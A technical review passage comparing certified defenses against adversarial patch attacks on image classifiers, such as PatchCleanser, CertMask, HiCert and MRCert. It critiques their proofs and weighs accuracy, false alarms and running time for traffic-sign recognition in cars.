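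The masks form a regular grid. Lyu and colleagues write $k$ as a product $m \times n$, using $m = 3$ and $n = 2$. For a patch of width $p$ and a mask of width $M$, they start a new mask every $(M - p)/m$ pixels across and every $(M - p)/n$ pixels down. A mask that runs off one edge continues at the opposite edge.

After classifying every masked copy once, the defense chooses a label by this rule:

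- If all the labels agree, return that label.
- If they disagree and one label appears exactly $k$ times, return that one.
- Otherwise, return the most common label.

The second line assumes that an attacker will spoil every view in which the patch is visible. The correct label should then appear only in the $k$ views that hide the patch, so a count of $k$ identifies it.

For a 2% patch on ImageNet, Lyu and colleagues report that CertMask with a vision transformer reaches 84.5% clean and 75.5% certified accuracy, compared with 83.9% and 62.1% for PatchCleanser. For a 2.4% patch on CIFAR-10, they report 96.4% certified accuracy, compared with 89.1% for PatchCleanser. If these figures measured the same thing as PatchCleanser's, CertMask would be the strongest recovery defense by a wide margin.

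### What the theorems cover

The abstract of *CertMask* promises a coverage condition and a proof of "its sufficiency for certification". The paper has four theorems, and an extended version by Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) gives their proofs:

- Theorem 1 states where a patch's centre must be for a given mask to hide it.
- Theorem 2 gives the minimum number of masks needed along a line.
- Theorem 3 gives a minimum for hiding every patch on an image at least $k$ times.
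- Theorem 4 shows that repeating one grid $k$ times uses at most twice that minimum.

(Theorem 3 rounds up before multiplying by $k$, which can overstate the minimum. That affects the claim to use as few masks as possible, not the coverage.)

The four results in *CertMask* establish that enough masks hide the patch, but none of them mentions the classifier, the correct label or the rule for choosing an output. PatchCleanser's proof starts from the same fact but goes on to show that the returned label is correct, a step *CertMask* lacks.

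### A patch that defeats the rule

The missing step can't be filled in, because the rule can return a wrong label even when the masks work as intended. The counterexamples below are not from the papers, but anyone can check them by counting.

Take a stop sign in a 224-pixel crop, a 32-pixel patch and the 48-pixel masks that Lyu and colleagues use for this patch size. Their formula gives

$$\left\lceil \frac{3 \times 224}{48 - 32} \right\rceil \times \left\lceil \frac{2 \times 224}{48 - 32} \right\rceil = 42 \times 28 = 1{,}176$$

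masks. Suppose six of them hide the patch completely, and the classifier answers "stop" for all six. A seventh mask leaves a thin strip of the patch visible, too little to fool the classifier, so this view also gives "stop". In the other 1,169 views, the patch works and the answer is "Speed Limit 45".

The labels disagree, so the first line of the rule doesn't apply. "Stop" appears seven times and "Speed Limit 45" 1,169 times, so no label appears exactly six times. The defense then returns the most common label, "Speed Limit 45". One extra correct view causes this error, even though the classifier was right in every view that hid the patch.

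An attacker doesn't need to arrange that extra view if the sticker is smaller, because more masks then cover it completely. At least 12 of the masks each fully cover a sticker 24 pixels wide, or about 8 cm on the 75 cm sign. If the classifier outputs "stop" in those views and "Speed Limit 45" in the rest, the count of "stop" is again not six, and the defense returns the wrong label.

Some full-size patches have the same effect, because the theorems guarantee coverage by at least $k$ masks, while the rule requires exactly $k$. Vertically, the masks start every 8 pixels, and those starting at rows 8, 16 and 24 all hide a patch on rows 24 to 55. This gives three vertical mask positions that cover the patch instead of the intended two. With at least three horizontal positions, nine or more masks cover the patch.

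A very weak patch can also succeed. If it changes the prediction to "Speed Limit 45" on six views and leaves it as "stop" on the other 1,170, the rule returns "Speed Limit 45" because that label appears exactly six times.

### Why another voting rule would not help

Changing the rule would not restore the guarantee. Suppose the stop sign has a patch at the top left. The classifier outputs "stop" when a mask hides the patch, but the attacker makes it output "Speed Limit 45" for all the other views.

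The second sign is a real "Speed Limit 45" sign with a patch at the bottom right. Masks at the top left leave this patch visible, so the attacker may be able to make the classifier label exactly those views "stop". The classifier labels all the other views "Speed Limit 45", either because the mask hides the patch or because the attacker leaves the label unchanged. The two signs then get the same label under every mask, so any rule that uses only these labels must give both signs the same answer and be wrong for at least one of them.

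PatchCleanser's proof holds even against an attacker with such fine control over hundreds of views. A real attacker may not have that much control, but *CertMask* gives no argument that would limit it.

Double masking can distinguish the two signs if the classifier meets the two-mask condition on both, because a second mask changes the false "stop" prediction on the speed limit sign but not the correct one on the stop sign. To recover the label from a single round of masking, a defense needs some other limit on the patch's influence, such as the small receptive fields used by the voting methods.

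### What the 75.5% probably measures

Lyu and colleagues neither describe how they certified images nor link to code, so readers have to infer the condition behind the 75.5% from the results.

In an experiment with a 3% patch on ImageNet, the defense had 82.0% clean and 78.6% certified accuracy with a single grid of masks ($k = 1$). It had exactly the same accuracies with six identical copies of a grid ($k = 6$). This is expected because an ordinary classifier produces the same output for the same masked image every time, so the extra coverage added no evidence about the patch.

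Certified accuracy fell to 74.0% when the six grids were shifted relative to one another. By the paper's formula, shifting the grids raises the number of different masks from 196 to 1,080. If an image counts as certified when the classifier is right under every mask taken alone, certified accuracy should fall, because more masks give the classifier more chances to fail.

CertMask's figure is also in line with a result in the PatchCleanser paper. There, a defense that only raises an alarm, and therefore needs correct labels only under single masks, reached 74.3% certified accuracy against a 2% patch. CertMask's smaller masks probably don't explain its lead over PatchCleanser, because Xiang and colleagues found that PatchCleanser's certified accuracy levelled off as they used more and smaller masks.

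So the 75.5% probably measures correctness under single masks, which is enough for certified detection but not for certified recovery. The figure shouldn't be compared with PatchCleanser's 62.1% until someone publishes a proof for the output rule.

The results for large patches raise a separate doubt. Lyu and colleagues report about 66.8% certified accuracy for a patch 130 pixels wide, and a mask has to be larger than the patch it hides. But in another experiment, they report only about 62% with 120-pixel masks, and accuracy falls steadily as masks grow. The 66.8% figure is hard to explain if the masks covered the patch.

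### Whether CertMask is faster

Lyu and colleagues describe their method as linear in the number of masks and PatchCleanser as quadratic. Those growth rates are correct, but the two methods use very different numbers of masks.

| Patch bound | Patch width | CertMask's mask width | Images CertMask classifies | Images PatchCleanser classifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22 pixels | 32 pixels | 3,060 | 36 to 666 |
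| 2% | 32 pixels | 48 pixels | 1,176 | 36 to 666 |
| 3% | 39 pixels | 56 pixels | 1,080 | 36 to 666 |

CertMask has to classify every masked copy of an image before it can count the labels. For a 2% patch, it classifies about 33 times as many copies as PatchCleanser does in its first round, which is often enough for a clean image. It also classifies more than PatchCleanser does in its worst case, provided PatchCleanser reuses the result for each pair of masks. Even a single CertMask grid has 196 masks for this patch size. The CertMask paper reports no measured running times.

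Lyu and colleagues attribute the higher clean accuracy at larger $k$ to fewer masks per image, but their formula gives more. A simpler explanation is the output rule, which lets one mislabeled view of a clean sign change the answer when $k = 1$ but requires a wrong label to appear exactly six times when $k = 6$.

### Four checks for a new certificate

An assessor can apply the same tests to any new defense, before looking at its accuracy.

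1. Read the conclusion of the main theorem. For recovery, it should state that the defended model returns the correct label for every attacked version of the image. A theorem about mask positions or the number of changed features is only one part of that.
2. Check that the proof covers the output rule the software uses, including ties and the fallback when no other case applies. A simple program can help. For each patch position, assign the correct label to every view that hides the patch and try different labels in the others. If the rule ever returns a wrong label, the proof must rule out that combination some other way.
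3. Compare the patch bound in the theorem with the one in the experiments. The bound should include smaller patches as well as the largest one, and the masks must cover every position after rounding to whole pixels.
4. Find the condition that the evaluation code tests before it counts an image as certified. For double masking and challenger masking, the code must test every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself. For PatchCURE, it must test pairs of feature masks and use the correct limit on how far the patch can spread.

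## Raising an alarm and certifying an input on the road

Correct labels under single masks are enough for a defense that may raise an alarm when it can't classify the sign. Such a defense only has to detect that the masked views disagree, without identifying which view hides the patch.

### One round of masks

According to the survey by Xiang and colleagues, Minority Reports (2020) was the first certified defense based on masking. It masks one area of the image at a time, each large enough to cover the patch, and classifies every masked copy. In its simplest form, it returns a label if all the masked copies get that label and raises an alarm otherwise.

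For a classifier $F$, a clean image $x$ with correct label $y$ and a covering mask set $M$, certified detection requires

$$F(x \odot m) = y \quad \text{for every } m \in M.$$

Suppose a clean stop sign meets this condition and an attacker adds a patch within the bound. At least one mask hides the whole patch, and under that mask the classifier still outputs "stop". If the patch changes the label of any other view, the labels no longer all match and the defense raises an alarm. Otherwise the defense returns "stop", so the attacker can't cause a wrong label without triggering the alarm.

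With 36 masks, the evaluator checks 36 copies of each image, compared with 666 for double masking. Every image that passes the two-mask check also passes the one-mask check. The weaker condition also helps with similar signs. In the earlier example, the digit that distinguishes "30" from "80" is 72 pixels high, so a single 64-pixel mask can't hide all of it. One classifier could therefore meet the detection condition on both signs, while PatchCleanser can certify at most one.

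The PatchCleanser paper compares its defense, which recovers the correct label, with one that only raises an alarm. Against a 2% patch on ImageNet, the alarm-only defense certified 74.3% of images and PatchCleanser certified 62.1%, but the alarm-only defense got its higher figure only at lower clean accuracy. When its clean accuracy was kept near 84%, it certified about 60%, so a defender who wants few false alarms gains nothing by giving up label recovery.

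The original Minority Reports was too slow for large images. According to Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *CrossCert*, it would take almost a month to process ImageNet. Later versions changed where the masks go or which network sees them:

- PatchGuard++ masks internal features with small receptive fields. With a 2% patch, it has 61.6% clean and 33.9% certified accuracy on ImageNet.
- ScaleCert checks a sparse set of neurons in the early layers, and has 58.5% clean and 55.4% certified accuracy. Its guarantee is weaker because an attack can still break the method that selects the neurons.
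- ViP's detection method uses a vision transformer that learned to reconstruct hidden parts of pictures. Its published figures are 83.7% clean and 74.6% certified accuracy.

### What a car can do with an alarm

An attacker can force constant alarms more easily than a particular misreading, because the patch only has to change the label of one masked view to raise an alarm. Each alarm leaves the car without a label. Dirt or ordinary graffiti could also trigger alarms by accident.

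*CrossCert* mentions two general responses to an alarm, discarding the image or passing it to a fallback task along with the warning. In a car with an attentive driver, the fallback can be to show no speed limit and prompt the driver to check the sign, which a person can usually still read under a small sticker. This works only if alarms are rare enough for the driver to take them seriously. In the tests on German road signs in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025), one-mask agreement would raise an alarm on about 24% of the clean signs that the network reads correctly.

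If there is no driver, the attacker can exploit whatever the car does after an alarm. If the car ignores the sign, a sticker that triggers the alarm has the same effect as hiding the sign. If it brakes, the sticker can stop traffic. A stored map could supply the missing speed limit, but not one from a temporary roadworks sign that isn't on the map. One open question in the survey is whether a vehicle could use depth measurements when it can't certify the camera image. Depth might confirm that an eight-sided plate stands beside the road, but it can't distinguish a printed 30 from an 80.

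Zhou and colleagues suggest taking several pictures in quick succession before deciding. This may remove false alarms caused by one awkward crop, but not alarms caused by a sticker, which is in every picture. It can also weaken the defense if the car accepts the first reading that comes without an alarm, because the attacker then needs the car to misread only one uncertified frame without raising an alarm.

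### False alarms missing from clean accuracy

The 83.7% for ViP doesn't count false alarms on clean images as errors. If the classifier reads a clean stop sign correctly but the defense raises an alarm, the sign still counts as a success. In a footnote, Xiang and colleagues identify this flaw in the clean accuracy reported for ViP, PatchVeto and a segmentation defense by Yatsura and colleagues, based on the papers as they stood in December 2022.

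Under strict one-mask agreement, a clean image gets the correct label without an alarm only if the classifier is right both without a mask and under every mask. The same images count toward certified accuracy. Clean and certified accuracy are therefore equal if alarms count as errors, which makes ViP's clean accuracy 74.6%. If a paper reports higher clean accuracy than certified accuracy for this rule, an assessor can tell that it did not count alarms as errors.

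Papers define certified accuracy differently, with some excluding clean images that trigger an alarm and others including them. Zhou and colleagues also found that the two main tables in the published paper on PatchCensor, a method closely related to ViP, used different measures under the same names, so they took PatchCensor's results from a corrected version.

### Two defenses that check each other

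CrossCert protects some images against forced alarms. It runs a version of PatchCleanser alongside a voting defense based on ablations, returns PatchCleanser's label, and raises an alarm if the two labels differ.

Suppose both defenses read a clean sign as "stop" and both have a recovery certificate for it. No patch within the bound can change either label, so the defenses still agree and the attacker can't trigger the alarm. Zhou and colleagues call this unwavering certification.

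If only the voting defense has a certificate, an attacker may be able to change PatchCleanser's answer to "Speed Limit 45", but the vote remains "stop" and the disagreement triggers the alarm. If only PatchCleanser has a certificate, its label stays correct, but the attacker may cause an alarm by changing the vote.

The full version also raises an alarm when PatchCleanser finds no mask that passes its second round. In the original algorithm, a certified image with a weak patch can fall back to the majority label, which is correct, so an alarm there would be false. CrossCert therefore tests every mask in the second round, including those that gave the majority label. On a certified image, the mask that hides the patch then always passes, so the algorithm never reaches the fallback.

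CrossCert can also certify detection for images that neither defense can certify alone. For each patch position, it lists the wrong labels an attacker might get from each defense. If the two lists have no label in common at any position, the attacker can't make both defenses return the same wrong label. This check raised certified detection on ImageNet with a 2% patch from 61.1% to 63.2%.

With the same patch, 39.5% of images were unwavering, compared with 44.7% for a 1% patch and 35.5% for a 3% patch. An attacker can neither change nor remove the label on these images. Similar speed limit signs are unlikely to be unwavering, because an unwavering image must pass both column voting and double masking, and both methods have trouble with signs that differ in one digit.

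The reported clean accuracy of 81.8% again does not account for alarms. Voting defenses of this kind label only about 71% of clean ImageNet images correctly, so the two halves of CrossCert probably disagree on at least 10% of clean images.

### When a mask makes the classifier misread a clean sign

One-mask agreement can't certify an image if even one mask makes the classifier misread it. Zhou and colleagues show a German "Speed Limit 50" sign that the classifier reads correctly without a mask but reads as "Speed Limit 100" under some masks. An attacker can put a patch beneath one of those masks and tune it until all the other views also give "100". The views then agree on the wrong speed, so no alarm goes off.

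Their defense, HiCert, also looks at the classifier's confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that accompanies each label. It raises an alarm in either of these cases:

- A masked copy gets a different label from the unmasked image.
- A masked copy gets the same label, but with confidence below a threshold $\tau$.

HiCert certifies a clean image if every wrong label under a single mask has confidence below $\tau$. If an attacker then adds a patch, one of the masks hides it. The copy with that mask is the same as before the attack, so its label and confidence are also the same. If its label is correct, it differs from the wrong label on the unmasked image, which triggers the alarm. If its label is wrong, its confidence is below $\tau$, which triggers the alarm even if the label matches the attacker's.

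For the "50" sign, a threshold of 0.8 is enough if the classifier never predicts "100" with 0.8 confidence or more. HiCert can't help when a mask causes a confident mistake. In one ImageNet example, hiding the dial of a combination lock made the classifier predict "padlock" with 0.95 confidence. Hiding a digit on a speed limit sign could cause the same problem.

PatchGuard++ uses confidence in the opposite way. It raises an alarm only when a masked image gets a different label with confidence above $\tau$, which reduces false alarms but makes certification harder. Zhou and colleagues compared the rules on ImageNet using the same vision transformer, 36 masks and a 32-pixel patch. The network's accuracy without an alarm was 82.5%.

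| Rule | Certified accuracy | Correct label without an alarm | Alarms on correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard++, threshold 0.8 | 42.4% | 82.0% | 0.7% |
| PatchGuard++, threshold 0.5 | 61.4% | 77.9% | 5.6% |
| One-mask agreement | 69.3% | 69.3% | 16.0% |
| HiCert, threshold 0.5 | 77.9% | 61.4% | 25.6% |
| HiCert, threshold 0.8 | 82.0% | 42.4% | 48.6% |
| HiCert, threshold 0.9 | 82.4% | 13.7% | 83.4% |

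At the same threshold, HiCert certifies the images that PatchGuard++ labels correctly without an alarm, and PatchGuard++ certifies those that HiCert labels correctly without an alarm, so their two accuracy columns are swapped. At a threshold of 0.8, almost half of the images that HiCert counts as certified set off the alarm even when they are clean.

Zhou and colleagues emphasise that HiCert narrows the gap between clean and certified accuracy to 0.1 points. At the threshold that achieves this, 0.9, it raises an alarm on 83.4% of the clean images the network gets right. At a threshold of 1, HiCert would certify every image by always raising an alarm, so certified accuracy alone is a poor way to compare these defenses.

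The extra alarms have some value. When HiCert raises no alarm on a clean image at a threshold of 0.8, the label is correct 97.5% of the time, compared with 91.3% for one-mask agreement. HiCert can also certify images that the network misclassifies without a patch, meaning it raises an alarm on the original and on every patched copy that still gets a wrong label. It certified about two-thirds of these images, while one-mask agreement with the same network could certify only one of 8,751.

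On German road signs, HiCert raised certified accuracy from 74.3% to 91.7% at a threshold of 0.8. PatchGuard++ certified 54.1% at the same threshold, which is also the share of clean signs that HiCert classifies correctly without an alarm. HiCert would interrupt the driver for about 45% of the signs that the network classifies correctly.

Allowing other patch shapes also increases false alarms. For one square patch covering 1% of an ImageNet image, HiCert certified 82.0% of 5,000 images and raised false alarms on 47.1% of those it classified correctly. For two squares with the same total area, certified accuracy fell only to 80.2%, but the false alarm rate rose to 61.2%.

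### HiCert against computed patches

Zhou and colleagues also attacked the defenses with digital patches on 500 images from each dataset. The attacker knew the network's weights but not which defense was running. For each image, the attack started from 80 random patches and improved each one over 150 steps. The researchers counted the defense as having failed on an image if, after any step, the patched image got a wrong label and raised no alarm.

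In the reported ImageNet tests, HiCert with a threshold of 0.8 withstood the attack on 94% of images, while one-mask agreement withstood it on 67.2%. The tests used patches 32, 64 and 96 pixels wide, but it is unclear which size these two figures refer to. PatchGuard++ with the same threshold withstood it on between 6.4% and 49.4% of images. On road signs, one-mask agreement failed for between 6.8% and 18.8% of images, depending on the patch size.

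The failures were mostly on uncertified images. With a 32-pixel patch, the attack beat one-mask agreement on almost all the uncertified ImageNet images and more than a quarter of the uncertified road signs. An attack designed to make the masked labels agree might have beaten it on more. Such an attack would matter less for HiCert at this patch size, because HiCert certifies about 94% of all ImageNet images, including misclassified ones.

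An alarm counts as a success in this test, so a defense that raised one on every image would score 100%. A car maker therefore can't tell from the 94% how often the vehicle would still read the sign correctly.

### From a test score to the image before the camera

Like PatchCleanser's certified accuracy, a certified detection score is measured on labelled test images and guarantees nothing about the image the camera is capturing now. The label can be wrong even when the alarm doesn't go off, because the image may be a patched copy of a sign that one-mask agreement can't certify, such as the "50" sign.

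A certificate for the car's image $\hat{x}$ must show that the defense returns the same label for every image that differs from $\hat{x}$ by at most one patch, since the clean original is one of them. Smoothing defenses can prove this from the vote lead alone. Zhou and colleagues credit the idea to Yatsura and colleagues (2023) in the MRCert paper.

The correct label is unknown on the road, so the natural way to certify an input with PatchCleanser is to use the classifier's label for the unmasked image instead. The car then checks that every copy with two masks gets that same label. If a patch on a certified sign changes the unmasked label, this check always fails. Suppose every two-mask copy of the clean sign is labeled "stop", and a patch changes the unmasked label to "Speed Limit 45". The copies in which a mask hides the patch are still labeled "stop", which doesn't match the unmasked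 label.

PatchCleanser still returns "stop" for this sign, but without proof that the label is right. Preparing for more patches in the usual way doesn't help, because however many masks the check uses, it still compares the masked labels with the unmasked label, which the attacker has changed.

### Certifying an attacked image with four masks

MRCert separates images whose unmasked label looks reliable from images that seem to carry a patch. It chooses a label as follows:

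1. If every copy with two masks gets the same label as the unmasked image, return that label.
2. Otherwise, look for one mask whose label stays the same under any two further masks. If there is one, return its label.
3. Otherwise, look for a pair of masks whose label stays the same under any two further masks. If there is one, return its label.
4. If nothing passes, return the unmasked label without a certificate.

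For an answer from step 1, MRCert issues a certificate if the label also survives any three masks. For an answer from step 2, it looks for a mask $m^*$ that satisfies

$$F(\hat{x} \odot m^* \odot m_1 \odot m_2 \odot m_3) = F(\hat{x} \odot m^*) \quad \text{for every } m_1, m_2, m_3 \in M.$$

When a mask covers the sticker on the attacked stop sign, the classifier outputs "stop". If it still outputs "stop" whichever three more masks are added, MRCert certifies that label, even though the classifier outputs "Speed Limit 45" for the unmasked image.

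The proof must cover every image that differs from $\hat{x}$ by one patch, including images that now have two patches. For any such image, let $m'$ be a mask that hides the difference. Whichever of the first three steps produces the image's label, it does so with at most two masks applied, and the label must stay the same when any two more are added. If those two are $m^*$ and $m'$, the masked image looks the same as $\hat{x}$ under the same masks, which number at most four and include $m^*$, so the label must be "stop". Step 4 never applies, because either $m^*$ alone or $m^*$ and $m'$ together would already have passed. The clean original is one of the images covered, so MRCert would also have returned "stop" for it.

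The certificate proves that the patch hasn't changed the answer, but that answer may still be wrong. If the defense would misclassify the clean sign as "Speed Limit 45", it can issue a valid certificate for the same mistake on an attacked copy.

Zhou and colleagues tested MRCert by attacking 500 ImageNet images with a 16-pixel patch, equivalent to a sticker about 5.4 cm wide on the 75 cm sign. The attacker knew the network but not MRCert's procedure. The undefended network misread about 427 of the patched images. MRCert returned the correct label with a certificate for about 150 of those (35.1%). PatchCURE certified none of them, as the argument above predicts, but it returned the correct label slightly more often across all 500 images (67.6% against 62.4%). With a 32-pixel patch, the share of misread images that MRCert labeled correctly with a certificate fell to 24.8%.

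An attacker who knew the procedure could try to prevent certification. MRCert guarantees that the attempt will fail if the clean image gets the correct label under every combination of four masks. On ImageNet, 38.7% of clean images met this condition for a 16-pixel patch and 15.6% for a 32-pixel patch. The 38.7% can exceed the 35.1% from the attack because it is a share of all clean images, while the attack result counts only patched images that the network misread.

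MRCert's clean accuracy was 81.3%, almost the same as PatchCURE's 81.6% with the smaller patch. Its certified accuracy on clean images was lower, at 57.8% compared with 63.5%, because it requires correct labels under three masks.

Four masks can hide much of the image. MRCert uses the PatchCURE network that divides the image into 14 vertical bands, each 16 pixels wide. A 16-pixel patch can touch two bands, so four masks can hide eight of the 14. They can hide 12 bands for a 32-pixel patch and all 14 for a 48-pixel patch. Even the 16-pixel patch is a problem for speed-limit signs, because two neighbouring masks cover the whole digit that distinguishes "30" from "80".

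Certifying the ImageNet validation set took 34 hours on one Nvidia 3090 graphics card. The set has 50,000 images, so each took about 2.4 seconds on average. A car travelling at 50 km/h would cover about 34 metres in that time.

The guarantee also assumes that every input image is either clean or altered only by one patch within the bound. The car can't check this from the picture. If someone covers a stop sign with a full-size "Speed Limit 45" poster, MRCert may certify "Speed Limit 45", because the poster looks like a clean sign under every mask.

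## What the guarantee costs in accuracy and computing time

A certified defense misclassifies some clean signs that the undefended network classifies correctly, classifies others correctly but without a guarantee, and takes longer to run. The extra errors occur in ordinary driving, while a missing guarantee matters only when someone has put a patch on the sign.

Xiang and colleagues tested PatchCleanser on ImageNet with a vision transformer and a patch covering 2% of the image. The defense lowered accuracy on clean images slightly but greatly increased computing time. The undefended network labelled 84.8% of clean images correctly and the defended one 83.9%. Certified accuracy was 62.1%, so another 21.8% of images were labelled correctly without proof that a patch could not change the label. The average time per image rose about 40-fold, from 16.7 to 672.4 milliseconds.

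Derandomized smoothing, as first published, was worse on all three measures. Its clean accuracy was 44.4%, compared with 76.1% for an undefended ResNet-50, and its certified accuracy was 14.0%. It took 4,740 milliseconds per image, more than 350 times as long as a ResNet.

The 0.9 points are a net figure. Masking can also correct a few of the network's mistakes, so the share of images that PatchCleanser newly misclassifies may be higher.

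### The defenses side by side

The table compares each defense with an undefended network. The ImageNet figures for clean accuracy are for a 2% patch, because clean accuracy changes slightly with the masks. The CIFAR-10 column gives the patch size in brackets.

| Defense | Year | ImageNet clean | Certified, 1% | Certified, 2% | Certified, 3% | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
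| None (ViT-B, extra training data) | 2021 | 84.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99.0% | 0% |
| PatchCleanser on that network | 2021 | 83.9% | 66.4% | 62.1% | 59.0% | 98.7% | 89.1% (2.4%) |
| None (ViT-B, no extra data) | 2023 | 83.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98.1% | 0% |
| PatchCleanser on that network | 2023 | 82.5% | – | 61.1% | – | 98.0% | 86.5% (2%) |
| PatchCURE, split after layer 6 | 2023 | 81.8% | – | 47.5% | – | 96.8% | 70.3% (2%) |
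| PatchCURE, split after layer 12 | 2023 | 78.3% | – | 44.2% | – | 95.3% | 67.6% (2%) |
| PatchCURE, 16-pixel bands, retested | 2026 | 81.4% | – | 53.4% | – | – | – |
| VOT (smoothing), retested | 2026 | 71.4% | – | 41.2% | – | – | – |
| *History:* none (ResNet-50) | 2020 | 76.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| *History:* PatchGuard with BagNet | 2020 | 54.6% | 32.3% | 26.0% | 19.7% | 83.9% | 47.3% (2.4%) |
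| *History:* derandomized smoothing | 2020 | 44.4% | 17.7% | 14.0% | 11.2% | 83.9% | 56.2% (2.4%) |
| *History:* interval bounds | 2020 | – | – | – | – | 47.8% | 30.8% (2.4%) |

The two 2026 rows come from tests that Zhou and colleagues ran for the MRCert paper. Their PatchCURE result is close to the originally reported 82.5% clean and 53.8% certified accuracy, which is probably for the same version, so the older figures seem reliable.

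Lyu and colleagues also list scores for the older defenses in their 2026 CertMask paper, and describe the comparison as a unified evaluation. But all except two of those scores match the PatchCleanser paper exactly and were probably copied from it. CertMask's own score of 75.5% is not in the table because CertMask has no proof that the label it returns is correct.

Much of the rise in clean accuracy since 2020 comes from better networks. In the PatchCURE paper, Xiang and colleagues replaced PatchGuard's BagNet with a vision transformer restricted to 16-pixel bands. Clean accuracy rose from 54.6% to 75.2%, but certified accuracy rose only from 26.0% to 29.9%. Using double masking instead of PatchGuard's way of combining features, on the same type of network, then raised certified accuracy to 47.1% and clean accuracy by about one point.

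PatchCleanser works with any classifier, but its accuracy also depends on which one is used. With a ResNet that scores 82.3% undefended, it reached 81.6% clean and 53.0% certified accuracy. The vision transformer was only about 2 points better on clean images but 9 points better on certified accuracy. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to vision transformers being more robust to missing pixels, as earlier work had found.

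### How certified accuracy falls as the patch grows

PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet falls by roughly half a percentage point for every pixel added to the patch's width. The mask widths in the next table come from the formula for 36 masks. The fourth column gives the largest share of the image that two of those masks can hide.

| Patch width | Share of the image | Mask width | Most that two masks hide | Certified accuracy |
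|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 pixels | 1% | 55 pixels | 12% | 66.4% |
| 32 pixels | 2% | 64 pixels | 16% | 62.1% |
| 39 pixels | 3% | 69 pixels | 19% | 59.0% |
| 64 pixels | 8% | 90 pixels | 32% | 46.1% |
| 112 pixels | 25% | 130 pixels | 65% | 20.5% |

When the patch is 112 pixels wide, half the width of the image, the classifier must recognise the object even when two masks leave barely a third of the picture visible. It does so for a fifth of the images, which is a good result with 1,000 possible labels.

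A team that tested the car only on clean signs would hardly notice this decline, because clean accuracy stays above 80% even with masks for a 112-pixel patch. At that size, about 60% of the images get the right label without a guarantee. Clean accuracy collapses only for extreme patches. At 192 pixels, each mask hides 77% of the image and clean accuracy is 0.1%, no better than guessing.

Derandomized smoothing reaches its limit at a smaller patch size. With 25-pixel bands, a 96-pixel patch can affect more than half the votes, so no image can be certified. Xiang and colleagues found a certified accuracy of zero at that size.

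### Why ten-class scores do not carry over

PatchCleanser certifies 96.4% of ImageNette images against a patch covering 2% of the image, compared with 62.1% of ImageNet images. The two tests differ mainly in the list of possible labels. They use the same resolution, type of network and masks, and ImageNette's photographs come from ImageNet.

If two masks hide a dog's muzzle and chest markings, an ImageNette classifier can still label the image from the ears and fur, because ImageNette contains only one breed of dog. ImageNet has more than 100 breeds, and several may look alike with the muzzle and chest markings hidden. The image cannot be certified if even one of its 666 masked copies is labeled incorrectly.

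PatchCleanser's results on other datasets show that the number of classes isn't a reliable guide by itself. The first six rows are for a vision transformer, and the last is for the ResNet-50 that Saxena and colleagues trained on German road signs using mask-aware training.

| Dataset | Classes | Patch | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers-102 | 102 | 2% | 99.6% | 98.0% |
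| ImageNette | 10 | 2% | 99.6% | 96.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 2.4% | 98.7% | 89.1% |
| SVHN | 10 | 2.4% | 97.8% | 71.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 2.4% | 92.7% | 69.2% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| German road signs | 43 | 2.4% | 93.7% | 60.0% |

Certified accuracy is 26 points higher on Flowers-102, a set of photographs of 102 kinds of flower, than on the SVHN house numbers, even though Flowers-102 has ten times as many classes. This is probably because a flower's colour and texture are visible all over the picture, so two masks can't remove them, while a digit depends on a few strokes that the masks can cover.

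Stop signs resemble the flowers and speed limit signs resemble the house numbers, so a sign classifier has to deal with both kinds of image. The mix of signs on the route determines which kind dominates. About a third of the German test signs were speed limits.

The result for German signs is the lowest in the table and the only one measured on the vehicle's actual task. The network may partly explain the low figure. With a ResNet, PatchCleanser certified 84.8% of the flowers and 65.3% of the house numbers, so the 60.0% for signs is less of an outlier than it looks.

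The defense lowers accuracy more on road signs than on ImageNet, even though signs are easier for an undefended network, which classified 99.2% of them correctly. Clean accuracy fell by 5.5 points on signs and 0.9 points on ImageNet. The share of images classified correctly but without a guarantee was 33.7% on signs and 21.8% on ImageNet. The papers that introduced PatchCleanser, PatchCURE and CertMask include no tests on traffic signs, so the small losses in clean accuracy they report are weak evidence of how these defenses would perform in a car.

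Zhou and colleagues reported 91.7% for HiCert on German signs. This figure is not comparable with PatchCleanser's 60.0%, because HiCert may output an alarm instead of a label.

### Time per frame

A camera that takes 30 frames per second leaves 33 milliseconds to process each frame. The next table gives the average time to classify one clean ImageNet image. The first column gives times from the PatchCleanser paper (Xiang et al., 2021), measured on one Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, and the second gives times from the PatchCURE paper (Xiang et al., 2023), measured on one RTX A4000.

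| Defense | RTX 2080 Ti | RTX A4000 | Certified accuracy, 2% patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ViT-B) | 16.7 ms | 7.5 ms | 0% |
| PatchCleanser, 36 masks | 672.4 ms | 460.6 ms | 61–62% |
| PatchCleanser, fewer masks | – | 82.7 ms | 55.1% |
| PatchCleanser, 4 masks | 78.8 ms | – | 44.3% |
| PatchCURE, split after layer 6 | – | 32.4 ms | 47.5% |
| PatchCURE, split after layer 9 | – | 21.1 ms | 46.7% |
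| PatchCURE, split after layer 12 | – | 10.3 ms | 44.2% |
| PatchGuard with BagNet | 44.2 ms | 11.5 ms | 26.0% |
| Derandomized smoothing | 4,740.0 ms | 2,476.8 ms | 14.0% |

On the older card, PatchCleanser at full strength took as long as 20 frames, and early derandomized smoothing took as long as 142. Even PatchCleanser's fastest setting took more than two frames, and it lowered certified accuracy by 18 points. The newer card was faster, but PatchCleanser with 36 masks still took almost 14 frames.

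PatchCURE, which masks internal features so that only part of the network has to run again, meets the limit in three of the versions listed. But the version split after layer 6 has less than a millisecond to spare, and the car also needs time to find and crop the sign. Splitting after layer 9 frees another 11 milliseconds and lowers certified accuracy by only 0.8 points, although clean accuracy falls from 81.8% to 80.0%.

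A frame may also contain several signs. Xiang and colleagues measured how many images per second each version could process in batches of four. From those figures, four signs would take about 21 milliseconds with the split after layer 12, 68 after layer 9 and 116 after layer 6, so only the fastest version would keep up at a busy junction.

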